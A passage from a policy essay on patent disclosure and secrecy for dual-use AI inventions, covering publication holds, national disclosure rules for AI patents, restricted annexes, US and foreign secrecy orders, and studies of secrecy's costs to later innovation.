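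Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data. The lag is somewhat longer for hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests.

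Suppose a company files a patent application in June 2027 for a method behind that month's best model. If downloadable models still trail the best models by four months, anyone will be able to download a model of similar overall ability by October 2027, 14 months before the patent office publishes the method. However, a similar score on a general index does not show that the downloadable model's developer used the same method, and it is weak evidence of a specialised ability such as designing toxins.

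### How much delay a hold really gains

A hold on publication stops gaining time once someone else makes the same invention and publishes it. RSA is a good example, because its inventors were not the first to find it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way of agreeing on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their version of Williamson's idea in 1976, and RSA followed in 1977. GCHQ's secrecy about Cocks's method lasted about 24 years but kept it from the public for less than four.

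In a simple model, let T be the length of the hold in months, and let m be the average number of months until someone independently makes the invention and publishes it. Suppose that if this hasn't happened yet, the chance that it happens in the next month is always the same. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that nobody has published after t months is e^(−t/m).

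The public gets the invention when the hold ends or when someone else publishes, whichever comes first. Each month of the hold therefore adds delay only if nobody has published yet. Adding up those chances from month 0 to month T, which means integrating e^(−t/m), gives the average delay:

expected delay = m(1 − e^(−T/m))

The table gives the expected delay in months.

| Average time to rediscovery | 1-month hold | 6-month hold | 18-month hold | 60-month hold |
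|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 18 months | 1.0 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 17.4 |
| 60 months | 1.0 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 37.9 |

Short holds gain a delay of most of their length. A one-month hold, roughly as long as the 30-day American review window for frontier models, gains almost a full month in every row. Long holds work only for inventions that other people are unlikely to make soon. Extending a hold from 18 months to 60 gains about nine days if rediscovery takes six months on average, and almost two years if it takes 60 months.

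The model assumes that nobody leaks or steals the invention and that the hold itself does not alert anyone to it. It also assumes a steady chance of rediscovery, whereas in AI the chance probably rises as tools improve. If the average time to rediscovery stays the same but rediscoveries cluster around it, a hold shorter than the average gains slightly more than the table shows, and extending a hold far beyond the average gains even less.

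The most serious omission is that a rediscoverer may not publish. An attacker who finds a new way to break into computers has good reason to keep it secret, and in the worst case every rediscoverer is such an attacker. If rediscovery takes six months on average, attackers would then have the method to themselves for about 12 months of an 18-month hold, and for 54 months of a 60-month hold. A government that imposes a long hold on such an invention should therefore confidentially inform the people who maintain the affected systems when the hold begins.

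To choose the length of a hold, we have to estimate m, and nobody has a good estimate for AI. The open-weight lag suggests that m may be well under a year for general model abilities, but it measures how long open-weight models take to match scores, and some of the matching may come from copying. Others took between two and six years to rediscover GCHQ's inventions, but these are a biased sample. People outside the agency know about them partly because they were rediscovered, and any secret invention that nobody has rediscovered is missing from the historical record.

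Officials can learn about m during the hold. Suppose they begin by thinking it equally likely that rediscovery takes 6 months on average or 60. If 18 months pass and nobody has published the invention, they should be about 94% confident in the longer figure, because an easily rediscovered invention would have had only a 5% chance of staying unpublished that long. Extending the hold then makes more sense than it did at the start. This is a good argument for holds that expire unless officials renew them, as American secrecy orders formally do. The argument depends on officials searching for rediscoveries before each renewal, and even a careful search will miss an attacker who rediscovered the invention and kept it secret.

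## Setting what a patent application must reveal

A hold delays publication of a patent application, but the public can eventually read all of it. A government can also change what the application contains. Patent law sets a minimum level of disclosure, because an inventor who explains too little should not get a patent. Anything above that minimum could stay out of the application or go into a file that only officials can see. However, patent offices and courts are still working out what the minimum is for AI inventions.

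### What American law requires

The American patent statute has three requirements for a specification. The written description requirement is that the text show the inventor had the claimed invention at the time of filing. Enablement requires that a skilled person be able to follow the text without undue experimentation. Best mode requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention. Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2161*, from an older edition of the examiners' manual, explains that these requirements are separate. For example, an application could give the exact structure of a molecule and still leave readers with no idea how to make it.

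To decide whether a patent application enables a claim, courts consider how much experimentation a reader would need to make and use the invention, how much guidance the application gives, how predictable the field is and how broad the claim is. Breadth has received more attention since 2023, when the Supreme Court held in *Amgen v. Sanofi* that 26 worked examples did not enable a claim to every antibody that performed a certain function. An AI developer who claims every neural network that can do some task has much the same problem.

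The requirement to disclose an invention's best mode has little effect in practice. Examiners cannot easily tell what an inventor is holding back, and since the America Invents Act nobody can invalidate a patent for failing to disclose the best mode. This weak enforcement is helpful for dual-use inventions, because the best mode probably includes the tuned settings that would save a malicious reader the most work.

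The USPTO's *Examining Computer-Implemented Functional Claim Limitations for Compliance With 35 U.S.C. 112* (2019) applies these rules to software that applicants define by what it does. The specification has to explain how the inventor's own program does the job, usually by giving the algorithm, even if a good programmer could write some program to do it. For a trained model, it is unclear whether "the algorithm" means the layout of the network, the training procedure or the finished weights. According to a Law360 analysis of decisions by the office's appeal board, the office was leaning towards requiring a description of the training data as well as the algorithm, but a lot of uncertainty remained, particularly for less familiar models.

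### Undisclosed training data in Europe

The European Patent Convention requires an application to disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but it has no best mode rule. The best-known AI case on the disclosure requirement is *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020), in which an appeal board of the European Patent Office (EPO) considered a way to calculate how much blood a heart pumps. The method used a neural network to convert a blood pressure curve measured away from the heart into the pressure in the aorta.

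The application's only guidance on training was that the data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. It did not specify which data would be suitable or include a single suitable dataset. The board held that a skilled person could not repeat the training and therefore could not carry out the invention.

The decision is weaker than its reputation suggests. The applicant never responded to the disclosure objection, so the board heard no argument against it. The board also had a second reason to refuse the patent: the invention was obvious, since a 2001 conference paper had already used a neural network for the same conversion.

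Commentators disagree about whether the board was right. In *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, Hagel warns that if applicants are allowed to leave out critical components, they will file speculative patents. The law firm Maucher Jenkins thinks the board should have dropped the objection or let the applicant prove with later evidence that the network worked. The firm adds that the much stricter approach some observers feared does not seem to have arrived.

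However, the objection succeeded again in *T 1669/21* (2024), where an EPO Board of Appeal rejected all six versions of a set of claims on monitoring wear in furnace linings. Reddie & Grose's *More guidance from EPO on sufficiency requirements for AI patent applications* lists what was missing, including the neural network's layout, the mathematical functions of its nodes, its learning method and a precise definition of its inputs and outputs.

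Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl review these two decisions and four others in *Shedding light on the black box* and find no fixed checklist for disclosure. An applicant can leave a gap if a skilled reader following the usual practice of the field would fill it correctly. Where the invention departs from usual practice, the applicant has to give directions. Six appeals are weak evidence of how often ordinary examiners raise the point, but the principle seems sensible.

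One of the six, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1425/21 (Distilled Machine Learning Models/Google)* (2024), concerned Google's application on distilling a large model into a smaller one. Google argued that applicants should not have to provide details of models and parameters because these go out of date so quickly. The board refused the application because it did not believe that any smaller model would perform as well as the larger one. It also remarked, though the refusal does not depend on this, that the application contained no example pair of models, no results and no explanation of how to set the main parameter. A reader would need a separate research programme to make the idea work across the whole claim.

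But distillation is now routine. Most engineers presumably learned it from a widely read paper that Google researchers published in 2015. So a description too thin for a patent can still be enough, with some outside reading, for a competent engineer who needs only one version to work.

*Mathematical methods*, part of the EPO's guidelines, requires applicants to disclose the characteristics of the training data that produce the technical effect, unless a skilled person could work them out without undue burden. Applicants generally do not have to disclose the dataset itself. European countries approved a similar, voluntary approach for their national offices in the EPO's *Common practice as regards the examination of computer-implemented inventions and artificial intelligence* (2023). This approach is useful for dual-use inventions because a description of the data's required characteristics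 is usually much less sensitive than the data.

### Correlation in Japan, parameters in China

Japanese examiners focus on whether the data could plausibly support the result. A reader must be able to infer that the model's inputs correlate with its outputs, according to the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *AI Related Inventions in Japan* (2024). To show this, the applicant can rely on general technical knowledge, an explanation or statistics in the application, or a performance test of the model.

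Training material from the Japan Patent Office (JPO) includes an application for an invention that estimates people's weight from their height and face shape. The broadest claim fails this test because it covers any measurement of face shape, while the application demonstrates a correlation for only one, the angle of the face's outline.

The blog post *日本AI發明專利的適格性筆記之二* (2024) describes another Japanese example, closer to drug discovery, in which a model predicts new fluorescent compounds. The applicant has confirmed compound A by experiment, but compound B is only a prediction. The claim to A stands, while the claims that rest on prediction alone fail. An applicant therefore gains little by listing untested molecules, which is helpful if some of them might be poisons.

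China's rules affect more generative AI patent applications than any other jurisdiction's. New guidelines took effect in January 2026, and China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) gives a translation. If an invention involves building or training a model, the specification should generally describe the necessary modules, layers or connections, and the specific training steps and parameters. If an invention applies a model in a particular field, the specification should explain how the inputs relate to the outputs.

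The guidelines include two worked examples. One application describes adding a standard component to a face-recognition network but does not specify where the component goes. That is acceptable because both the network and the component are well known, and the component works in any position. The other describes a system that predicts cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the patient's face. Its disclosure is insufficient because the applicant does not identify which of dozens of blood indicators matter, gives no reason to think that faces reveal most cancers, and reports no test results.

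The table simplifies the four sets of rules.

| Information | United States | EPO | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Enough to show how the program works | Whatever a skilled reader would not choose anyway | Mostly left to the skilled reader | Necessary modules, layers or connections |
| Training data | Probably a description, but unsettled | Characteristics that produce the effect | Grounds to infer a correlation | How inputs relate to outputs |
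| Training procedure and parameters | Enough to avoid undue experimentation | Directions where the effect depends on them | Mostly left to the skilled reader | Specific steps and parameters |
| Test results | Helpful, mainly in unpredictable fields | Some support, but not full proof | One way to show correlation; important for predicted compounds | Their absence can count against the applicant |

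None of the four routinely asks for trained weights, so a government that wanted to keep weights out of patent files would not have to change the law.

### How much readers learn

For *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), the Stanford law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette asked nanotechnology researchers whether they read patents. Nearly two-thirds had, and 60% of those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons said they had found useful technical information. A broader survey she published in 2017 also found that many researchers read patents and learned from them. The answers are self-reported, and a patent can be useful without teaching readers enough to reproduce the invention. Still, the results are evidence against the common view that nobody learns from patents.

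Patent offices do little to raise the standard. Only a small share of American applications receive a rejection for inadequate disclosure. In a few hours, an examiner can find an older patent that resembles the invention, but can hardly show that an experiment would fail.

AI drafting tools may make this worse. Stanford University reports that Ouellette, the former patent examiner Victoria Fang and the engineering professor Nicholas Ouellette had three tools write specifications for four technologies in fluid dynamics. The tools were ChatGPT-4o and two that specialise in patents, Edge and Vaero. For two existing technologies, the drafts contained some mistakes but generally had enough detail for a skilled researcher to repeat the work. None of the tools found a workable solution for the other two technologies, which were hypothetical, but they still wrote plausible specifications. The researchers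 judged that the drafts would often get past an examiner.

Four technologies are a very small sample, and current models are far better than ChatGPT-4o. A newer model might solve some of the hypothetical problems, or it might only write more convincing nonsense. Ebrahim, another law professor, similarly worries that imaginary inventions that meet the formal requirements could overwhelm patent offices.

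The Stanford researchers would require inventors to implement a version of an invention before filing or meet a stricter disclosure standard. They would also bring in outside experts and allow more than the current nine months to challenge a patent's disclosure. These are good ideas for most patents, but the first two create risks for dual-use inventions. An inventor who has built a working version has more dangerous detail to disclose, and using outside experts means more people see an application before it is published.

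*Vagueness in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrero Guillén and Breckwoldt Jurado, 2023) compared two European AI patents and found that they disclosed very different amounts. One of its proposals, to ask for standard performance metrics and benchmarks, carries less risk because a benchmark score shows how well a model works without showing how to build it.

### Vague patents as a safeguard

If readers often cannot reproduce an invention from its patent, vague patents may give the public some protection. A description that leaves out the training data is less useful to a would-be attacker with little expertise.

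Applicants leave out what is commercially valuable, which may have nothing to do with what is dangerous. A company might withhold harmless tricks for cleaning data but disclose a hazardous compound in full as a worked example, because chemists rely on worked examples to get patents. Government laboratories and better AI tools can also work out many of the details that applicants omit.

As Nicholas Ouellette points out in the Stanford account, a patent that does not explain how to make an invention is still a legal barrier to researchers who later work it out. Some of those researchers may be building defences. It would be better to decide which details to withhold and enforce full disclosure of the rest.

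### Three tiers of disclosure

A government could sort the contents of a sensitive application into a public part, a restricted annex and material that no office collects. Three questions would settle where each item goes:

1. Does a skilled reader need the item to make and use the invention as claimed? If so, it goes in the public part, unless the applicant narrows the claim so that readers no longer need it.
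2. Would the item save a harmful reader substantial work, compared with what is already public? If not, it can also go in the public part.
3. Do officials need their own copy? If a summary or a demonstration would be enough, the item stays with the applicant. Otherwise it goes in the annex.

The first question is meant to stop applicants from moving the core of an invention into the annex, which would let them hold both a patent and a trade secret on the same thing. Because applicants have this incentive, officials should make the final decision on what counts as hazardous. If even the narrowest worthwhile claim requires giving readers dangerous detail, sorting detail between the application and the annex will not help, and the government has to consider keeping the whole application secret or refusing the patent.

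An annex also should not count as earlier work against other inventors until the public can read it. Otherwise, an examiner could refuse an application by citing a document that the applicant is not allowed to see.

Patent law already allows restricted access to samples of living things. A written description is often not enough to recreate a particular bacterium, so the inventor deposits a sample. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit at a recognised collection is valid in every member country, and the collection must keep the sample for at least 30 years. In Europe, an applicant can ask that only an independent expert receive samples until the patent is granted. In the United States, restrictions on public access must end when the patent is granted.

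A trained model is also hard to recreate from a written description, and several scholars have proposed deposits for AI. Ebrahim suggests a data deposit as an alternative form of disclosure. Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal describe applicants confidentially giving the patent office cleaned training data, weights or a runnable model, so that examiners or accredited auditors can reproduce the results.

The comparison with bacteria is useful but limited. The treaty shows that countries can share a depositary and that an expert can have access before the public does. But someone who steals a vial needs a laboratory to use it, whereas stolen weights can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. Biological deposits also eventually become available to the public, while a dangerous annex might have to stay closed for decades. A deposit of weights would be a very attractive target for thieves, and the office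 could get most of the same evidence by testing the model on the applicant's own computers.

The other precedent is the power to leave passages out of a published application. The EPO may omit matter contrary to "ordre public" (public order) or morality under Rule 48 of the European Patent Convention's implementing regulations. Article 21(6) of the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which governs international applications, gives WIPO a similar power but requires it to supply the omitted passages to anyone who asks, so the power as written is nearly useless for security.

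Both rules suit obscene or inflammatory statements better than accurate technical instructions. They also require the office to say where it omitted words or drawings and how many. If the omitted passage is hazardous, a hostile reader learns where to look and roughly how much there is to find. A rule for dual-use inventions should instead require a standard notice on every application that has an annex, without marking the gaps.

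To stop one country from publishing what another withholds, countries would need to recognise one another's annexes, much as they recognise biological deposits. Until they do, annexes will work best for inventions filed in a single jurisdiction, as most generative AI inventions are.

### Proving facts about a hidden model

Bonadio and colleagues also discuss a cryptographic way to support a patent without revealing the model. The applicant starts by computing a short fingerprint, called a hash:

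C = H(w, D, r)

Here w stands for the model's weights, D for the data, and r for a random number that prevents outsiders from checking guesses about the contents. The applicant publishes the fingerprint C, which fixes the date. Finding another model with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the applicant cannot swap in a better model later.

The applicant then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The proof could show that the applicant knows values of w, D and r that produce C, and that the model with weights w scores at least 90% on the data D.

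Bonadio and colleagues seem wrong to say that such proofs would satisfy enablement and best mode. A proof shows that a working model exists, but a reader learns nothing from it about how to build one. It could support written description, since it is good evidence that the inventor had a working model on the date of the fingerprint. It would also expose some imaginary inventions, because an applicant cannot prove a score for a model that does not exist.

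The proof's value depends on the statement it proves. A score of 90% means little if the applicant chose easy data, and no score on a finite test can show that a model is harmless on every input. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than running the model, so the technique currently suits small models better than the largest ones. An auditor with access to the model can learn more for less money, and can ask questions the applicant did not expect. Proofs are more attractive when the two sides have no auditor they both trust, as might be the case for a company and a foreign patent office.

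They also suggest publishing a simple approximation of the hidden model, such as a decision tree that imitates its answers. This needs care for dual-use inventions, because a simple set of rules for recognising toxic molecules could be more useful to a poisoner than the model's weights.

### Whether a partly hidden invention deserves a patent

The main objection to restricted annexes is that inventors should not receive a patent unless the public can reproduce the invention, because disclosure is what they give in exchange for the patent. Disclosure is also a treaty obligation under Article 29 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to make applicants disclose an invention clearly enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

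Defenders of annexes could answer that, under the first sorting question, the public part has to enable the claimed invention without the annex, so readers get everything that the inventor must disclose in return for exclusivity. This is a better answer than pointing out that many patents already teach little, which is true but is a reason to improve those patents rather than to hide more.

Under this approach, a company that withholds part of its know-how has to claim less, because a patent must enable the full scope of its claims. The company might get a patent on designing treatments for one group of diseases, but not on designing molecules for any purpose. Some companies will choose trade secrecy instead, in which case officials may see nothing at all. That is a real drawback, though a company with a valuable drug method usually has strong reasons to want a patent.

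The objection is harder to answer when the useful part of an invention is also the dangerous part. For example, everyone who wants to use a much cheaper training method needs the same few pages, whether their purpose is good or harmful. An annex cannot separate the useful details from the dangerous ones, so a government would have to choose between publishing the method, holding it back and refusing the patent.

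### Sorting a drug-discovery application

Drug discovery is a more promising case. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported an experiment at a small American company. Its model normally proposed molecules with a desired medical effect and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. To prepare for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted or how many a chemist could produce.

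If the company applied for a patent on the medical version of such a model, an office could sort the contents like this.

| Category of information | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose, claims and general method | Public | Readers need them, and similar methods are well known |
| Network layout and training steps for the medical task | Public | Readers need them to build the model |
| Characteristics of the medical training data | Public | The medical effect depends on them |
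| Accuracy on medical tests | Public | It supports the claims and helps a poisoner very little |
| Drug candidates that the company has made and tested | Public, after a toxicity check | They support claims to the molecules |
| Specially prepared toxicity data and tuned toxicity settings | Annex | They could save a harmful user work |
| Summary of misuse tests and safeguards | Annex | Officials need it to judge the risk |
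| Trained weights | Not collected | Officials can test the model at the company |
| Toxic molecules from misuse tests, and ways to make them | Not collected | They support no medical claim, and a leak could be very harmful |

The toxicity settings are the most debatable entry. If the company claims a model that avoids toxic molecules, readers need to know how it does so, and Chinese examiners may want specific parameters. The company could publish one workable setting and put the finely tuned one in the annex. American law formally requires the applicant to disclose the best version, but a legislature could let disclosure in an annex satisfy that rule.

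Whether to disclose the toxic molecules is an easier decision. A medical patent does not need them, and under the Japanese approach untested predictions would gain the company little. The company can tell officials in a summary that the model proposes dangerous molecules, without giving them the list.

Sorting would protect the public only modestly in this case. The 2022 paper already disclosed that a drug-discovery model can be repurposed this way, and people with the right expertise can build a similar model from public data and software. Restricting the company's settings might delay them by a few weeks. Keeping the list of molecules out of the patent file probably matters more, since a chemist could use the list without any AI. The company would still have its own copy unless it deleted it.

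## Withholding a sensitive application from publication

When an annex cannot separate an invention's useful details from its dangerous ones, as with the cheaper training method, a government can keep the whole application secret. The United States does this under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Locke explains in *The Invention Secrecy Act* (2019) that Congress had allowed such secrecy only in wartime until the Act extended it to peacetime.

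### From filing to secrecy order

Suppose a California company applies for a patent on the training method in January 2027, and the patent office's screening staff refer the application to the defence agencies. According to *Patent Security Reviews*, published by the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), DTSA then circulates the text to the armed services and sends their combined recommendation back to the patent office. The Department of Energy can review the application too.

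A referral alone can delay publication. Under the rules in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the office cannot publish an application under security review until six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later. Since publication normally comes at 18 months, only late referrals delay it. An application that reaches the agencies in month 17 stays unpublished until at least month 20.

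If an agency asks for a secrecy order, the Commissioner for Patents must issue one. "I don't know of any time when we didn't take the recommendation," a patent office official told Inventors Digest.

There are three types of order, and they differ a great deal in what they allow:

- A Type I order covers unclassified technology that is subject to export controls. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office explained in 1991 that the owner can still make and sell the invention, even abroad, as long as everyone involved knows about the order and the owner has any export licence it needs.
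- A Type II order covers classified or classifiable material whose owner has a security agreement with the Pentagon. The owner handles the invention like any other classified information.
- A Type III order covers everything else, including inventions that are sensitive enough to classify but belong to someone with no security agreement. The owner cannot tell anyone new about the invention without permission, although many of these orders come with a permit that relaxes the rule.

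A Type III order without a permit would be very awkward for an AI company, because the company could not tell anyone new about the invention, including its own employees. The order does not forbid using the invention, so the company could presumably keep training models with its method and selling access to them, but it could not explain the method to a newly hired engineer.

The order covers the invention as well as the application, so the company also cannot publish a research paper about the invention. If the company has already described the method to an American citizen in the United States, it must warn that person about the order. If it has told a foreign national, it must not mention the order to that person and must instead report the conversation to the patent office. The manual gives no reason, but a warning would show the listener that the information was valuable.

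Examination continues until the application is ready for grant, and then stops. A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed annually without limit. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* notes that orders in force during a war last until a year after the fighting ends.

### Appeals, penalties and compensation

The company can petition the patent office to lift the order. The office forwards such petitions to the defence agency, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), so the agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether to lift it. If it refuses, the company has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift orders, and another 20 to modify them or allow a disclosure. More than 6,500 orders are in force, but most apply to people working with government support, who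 may have little reason to object.

An agency may also agree to lift an order if the applicant deletes the sensitive material and readers can still make and use the invention. This could work for the drug-discovery company, which might remove its tuned toxicity settings, but it would not work for the training method.

Anyone who knowingly and wilfully discloses a secret invention faces up to a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The patent office can also treat the application as abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term would presumably matter to its executives.

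The right to compensation begins once the patent office confirms that only the order is preventing a grant, according to Counsel Stack's *Right to compensation*. The owner first applies to the agency responsible for the order. If they cannot agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest.

Proving a loss is hard when the owner was not allowed to show the invention to customers or investors. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could count as damage, but the inventor got nothing after trial because the evidence was too speculative. Two other inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the following year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The value of a general training method would be even harder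 to prove because it depends on what other companies would have built with the method.

### Permission to file abroad

Inventors could otherwise avoid a secrecy order by filing in another country first, so American law requires a foreign filing licence for inventions made in the United States. Filing an American application counts as a request for the licence, and the patent office usually answers on the filing receipt. If six months pass with neither a licence nor a secrecy order, the applicant may file abroad.

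An applicant who files abroad too early can lose the American patent and may face criminal penalties. The USPTO can grant a retroactive licence if the early filing was an honest mistake and the application contains nothing secret. For most companies, getting a licence is routine paperwork. The USPTO expects 144 requests a year for retroactive licences and 6,948 for fast permission from people who have no American application on the invention, the latter at a standard fee of $235 each.

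Whether these rules apply depends on where the invention was made, not on the inventors' citizenship. This leaves a gap for AI companies with laboratories in several countries. Under American regulations, the patent office will not show defence agencies any application on an invention made outside the United States. If an American company's London laboratory invents a training method, the Pentagon will not review it even if the company files in Washington. British officials would have to identify it as sensitive instead.

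### How many orders there are

The table's figures through fiscal 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. American fiscal years end in September. The 2025 figures for orders in force and orders on private inventors come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney. The other two 2025 figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page evidently updated since 2024. It is a weak source, but its figures exactly account for the change in the total.

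| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Lifted | New, on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The examiners' union gives a figure of about 50 new orders a year, which matches only the first two rows. The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy, with 168 orders, and the Air Force, with 113. Just over half of all new orders from 2020 to 2024 were Type I, which still lets the owner do business.

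The zero for private inventors in 2024 looks odd because agencies issued 102 Type III orders that year, and these are only for inventions in which the government has no known property interest, according to the patent office's 1991 description. Perhaps officials count a defence contractor's own inventions separately from private inventors'. Whatever the reason, the last column may not include everyone who develops an invention without government money.

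A secrecy order expires after a year unless renewed, but agencies lifted only 30 of roughly 6,500 in 2025. They may have good reasons for each renewal, though it seems unlikely that so few inventions became public knowledge or lost their military value. Even lifting an order rarely leads to a patent. Agencies lifted 77 orders in 2018, and the patent office told the Federation of American Scientists that it had no record of a patent on any of those inventions.

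No secrecy order on an AI model or training method seems to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the statistics do not show which technology each order covers and owners under these orders cannot describe their inventions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has the most obvious interest in software, sponsored two new orders in 2024 and none in the four years before.

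### Two secrecy orders in 1978

The best-known secrecy orders on private communications inventions date from the spring of 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and three colleagues in Seattle had applied for one on a cheap voice scrambler called the Phasorphone. Both applications received secrecy orders at the NSA's request.

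Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted that order in June, less than two months after issuing it. Nicolai's group also went to the press and to Congress, and got its own order lifted in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later conceded that the Davida order had been a mistake.

The protests worked quickly, but the inventors had advantages that others may lack. A university chancellor argued Davida's case, and academic cryptographers were already publishing similar work, which made secrecy look pointless. In AI too, a secrecy order on a researcher in an open field would probably draw attention to the subject officials want to keep quiet. An order on a company that prefers secrecy might never become public.

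### How other countries do it

Britain, Japan, China and Germany have similar powers under their own statutes, but they made different choices about several parts of the procedure.

| Design choice | United States | Britain | Japan | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Defence agency | Patent office at first, then a minister | Prime minister, through the Cabinet Office | Defence patent office for military inventions, ordinary patent office for others | Patent office, with the defence ministry |
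| How fast the applicant is free to file abroad | 6 months | 6 weeks | Up to 10 months in listed fields | About 2 months, or 4 if a full review follows; both can be longer | 4 months |
| Who pays for losses | Agency, if the owner proves damage | Government, for hardship and at its discretion | Government, for losses that would normally result | Government, with a payment when it grants a defence patent | Government, for losses the owner cannot reasonably be expected to bear |
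| Whether the owner may use the invention | Yes, within the limits on disclosure | Yes, within the limits on disclosure | Only with permission | Mainly for approved users | Yes, if it stays secret |
| What happens to the patent | Waits | Waits | Waits | Office grants it in secret | Office grants it in secret |

Germany's four-month deadline for secrecy orders is a good model for AI. If the patent office has issued no order by then, an applicant who is unsure whether the invention needs secrecy may assume that it does not. This pushes officials to decide while the decision still matters. Britain's six weeks would be even better for applicants, but may be too short to test a claim about a new AI method. A UK resident needs permission to file abroad only if the application concerns military technology or could harm national security or public safety, so most people can ignore the rule.

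Germany and China can grant a patent in secret, which settles whether the invention deserved one and gives the owner a better basis for claiming compensation. However, competitors cannot avoid infringing a patent they are not allowed to read. Japan's restriction on use is the most drastic choice in the table. It makes sense if using an invention would reveal it, but for an AI training method it could stop a company from training its own models. No orders are known so far, so nobody can tell how generously the Japanese government would grant permission or pay for losses.

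China also requires a secrecy review before anyone files a patent application abroad for an invention made in China, and an applicant who skips the review cannot get a Chinese patent on that invention.

### Sharing secret applications with allies

A secrecy order in one country is of little use if another publishes the same application. Under a 1960 NATO agreement, an inventor with a secrecy order in one member country can get permission to file in another, which then imposes an order of its own. The second country can require the applicant to give up any claim for losses caused only by that secrecy. Nine of the new American orders in 2024 originated abroad.

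The United States has such arrangements with 18 countries, including non-NATO countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. They do not cover the European Patent Office, so an American applicant has to file separately in each country through the agency responsible for the order.

These arrangements protect an invention only after one of the participating governments has found it. They cannot stop a company in a country outside the group from making the same invention and publishing it. The group included many of the countries capable of nuclear design work in 1960, but it does not include China, whose developers currently make the best open-weight models.

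### The cost to later inventors

The best evidence on how secrecy affects innovation comes from the Second World War. The patent office put more than 11,000 applications under secrecy orders, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of the orders together at the end of the war. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2019) uses this mass lifting to study inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time.

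Gross compared secret patents with one another, because officials had picked these inventions for their importance and comparing them with ordinary patents would be misleading. Patents filed in 1940 stayed secret for about five years, and those filed in 1945 for less than one. The 1945 patents later received 15% more citations, according to a summary by ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank. Secrecy might not explain the whole difference, since inventions from 1945 may also have been closer to what post-war companies wanted to build.

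The published version of *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* found that affected companies moved their patenting away from the technical classes in which they had received wartime orders, and that this lasted until at least 1960, long after the government had lifted the orders. The companies may have kept later inventions secret or changed what they researched.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), the other main study, examined later secrecy orders, issued under the 1951 Act. It used two-level matching to compare inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones that had none. It measured follow-on invention by citations and by how closely the text of later patents resembled the original. Inventions under secrecy orders had far fewer successors by both measures, and the shortfall continued after the orders ended.

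Matching can miss important differences between patents, since two can look alike in their text and classification although only one has an important military use. Military inventions may also attract fewer civilian successors even without secrecy. The study can only use inventions that eventually became public, which may be less sensitive than the thousands still secret. Still, the two studies use different periods and methods, and both find that secrecy reduces later invention.

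Neither study measures how much harm secrecy prevented, and both findings are compatible with a large security benefit or with none. Gross concludes that the wartime orders kept the technology out of public view, which is necessary for preventing harm but does not prove that an enemy would otherwise have used it. If secrecy worked, we would also expect fewer successors, because neither competitors nor enemies could build on an invention they could not learn about.

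Secrecy would probably be less effective for AI than the wartime result suggests. During the war, government contracts gave officials unusual control over research, and foreign scientists could not simply post their results online. Today, a secrecy order on a general AI method would gain little time if others were close to rediscovering it, but it would still burden the method's owner.

### Free speech

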